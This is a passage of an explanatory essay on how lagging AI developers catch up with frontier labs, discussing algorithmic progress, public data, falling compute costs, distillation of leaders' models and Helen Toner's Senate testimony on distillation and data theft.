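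Gundlach and colleagues put total progress since 2012 at only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the scale of a small experiment. If this finding is right, published ideas help companies with large budgets most. A follower also has trouble recognising an idea that works best at large scale, because it may look unimpressive in the tests the follower can afford. A leader that demonstrates the idea in a large model removes that doubt, as OpenAI did for large Transformers with GPT-3.

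The Transformer and Chinchilla's rule explain why a follower in 2023 could do far more with its chips than anyone could in 2012. But leaders could use these ideas too, so the ideas do not explain why the follower was only months behind OpenAI.

### Better data, much of it public

Data may deserve more of the credit than these studies give it. Nanochat, an open program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains a model about as good as GPT-2 for $73. By Karpathy's estimate, the original cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers one possible breakdown of this 600-fold fall:

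- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 5 from better learning methods
- 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently
- 8 from better data

These are rough guesses by someone who says they have no experience training language models. But nanochat's code and training text are public, so the example shows that a follower can match a seven-year-old model for less than $100 without secret methods or data.

Patel and Han (2026) took a more systematic approach in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, comparing gains from public model recipes with gains from public datasets between 2019 and 2025. The datasets began with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 they included UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text that improves models. At the fairly small scale they tested, most of the gain came from data, though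 they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress.

If so, followers owe part of their progress to people outside the frontier companies. For example, nanochat trains on text from Hugging Face.

### How fast old capabilities get cheaper

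A follower can gain on a leader even if progress at the frontier is slow, because it only has to reach a level that somebody has already reached. The training compute needed for a given capability had fallen 16- to 60-fold a year since 2023, according to an informal estimate from December 2025. The MIT study's 50-fold fall took at most 26 months, which is at least sixfold a year.

The calculation used the Artificial Analysis index, which averages ten tests. For each of several scores, the author found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold a year in an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data.

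Two of Alibaba's models illustrate the trend. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored higher after training with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-eleventh as much. But the newer model is a reasoning model and generated about seven times as much text to answer the same tests, so some of the computation had moved from training the model to using it.

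Commenters thought the estimate was too high and the method unreliable. The trend lines for individual scores ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year. One reader suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had distorted the result by making later models look good by comparison. The author repeated the calculation without them, which lowered the average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. The reader withdrew that objection but still expected recent models to look better than they were, because developers tune them for the tests and some test questions leak into their training data.

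The method also picks out the models with the lowest compute, so any model whose compute is underestimated can set the trend. It counts distillation as progress without counting the teacher's compute. The author estimated overall progress at 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2-fold and 200-fold. At 2-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of a leader's compute would need more than three years to match the leader's current model. At 200-fold, it would need about five months.

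### Three ways to make up for less compute

Epoch AI examined the same problem from the follower's side in its April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined. Epoch AI considered whether followers could make up for a gap that large by inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. If one of these makes both the leader and the follower three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

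Epoch AI doubts that followers can invent methods faster than leaders do. Followers are short of compute, so they have a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, and DeepSeek has had notable successes. But leaders can run more experiments, and they pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for cost of living.

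Replication can be very fast. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. But Anthropic had plenty of compute. Even a follower that learned a leader's whole method on release day would need perhaps three months to train a model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

Epoch AI cites an economic study which found that a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technologies increased their research spending by 10%. That benefit is substantial, but it seems far too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage. The comparison is loose, because market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn, not how much compute it saves.

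Followers' own budgets are more direct evidence, because copying should reduce the need for experiments. The table uses figures from Denain and Wu. The last column shows each company's research compute spending on everything except final runs, divided by its spending on final runs.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Other research per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
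| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Both followers still spent several times as much on experiments and other research as on final training runs, so copying had not made that work unnecessary. But both spent less on it per dollar of final training than OpenAI did. MiniMax's lower ratio depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. With three companies and such wide ranges, the figures are consistent with either a modest saving from copying or none.

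Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three, because a follower can use it on a leader's model without giving the leader anything in return. It also takes little data. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, and MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude. But distillation transfers some abilities to small models better than others. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 83.9% on MATH, compared with R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%.

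The essay tentatively concludes that distillation might reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and that replication helps less. A possible exception appears in one of its footnotes, where Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If that is right, DeepSeek roughly matched o1 on mathematics with a tenth of the training compute. The essay allows for such exceptions after a large breakthrough, when the first version of a new method is likely to be wasteful. Moreover, the tenfold gap it considers is in companies' total compute, which they use for experiments and serving customers as well as training.

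That gap may have grown since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending was $433 million in 2023 and has risen about fourfold a year since then.

### Distillation is one cause among several

The debate in Washington over how Chinese developers keep up has focused on distillation. Toner (2026) argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that this focus is too narrow. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

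She accepted that the evidence of distillation was strong. Anthropic had reported that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they followed so quickly. It can replace some of the work of making training data, but a follower still has to design the model, train it and pay for the chips.

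Toner said other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, mattered at least as much. Chinese researchers produce innovations of their own, and people who change employers take methods with them. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers seized four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

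She did not measure any of these causes in her testimony, and she acknowledged that public information does not show how much distillation helps. Her view and the House committee's claim that much of China's progress depends on distillation are both judgements from incomplete evidence. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving fits either view, because a follower could save that much through distillation and still need other help to stay within months of the frontier.

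### Four routes that nobody has separated

No study has yet measured separately how much followers gain from papers, demonstrated feasibility, distillation and staff moves. A formula like MIT's cannot separate these routes, because the same route can affect different terms. Suppose a company trained its next model with ten times the compute because ChatGPT had succeeded. The improvement would be counted under compute, although the company would not have spent the money without OpenAI's example. If the company hired engineers from OpenAI, any lasting benefit would appear in its company term, together with the benefit of any regular distillation. A published method would count as shared progress if most developers adopted it at once, and as a company advantage if only a few did.

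The routes also work together. A follower might learn from an announcement that long chains of thought work, find a suitable algorithm in a paper, hire somebody who can keep the training stable, and start from examples generated by another model. If the project needed all four, it would have failed without any one of them, so dividing the credit into percentages would be misleading.

Sudden changes in access would provide better evidence. If American companies blocked large-scale distillation, researchers could check whether the followers that had relied on it fell behind others with similar compute. They could also compare followers that hired from a leader with those that did not, though a company that can attract those employees probably has other advantages. The effect of demonstrated feasibility would be hardest to measure, because it mainly affects which projects companies decide to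 start, and they rarely publish records of those decisions.
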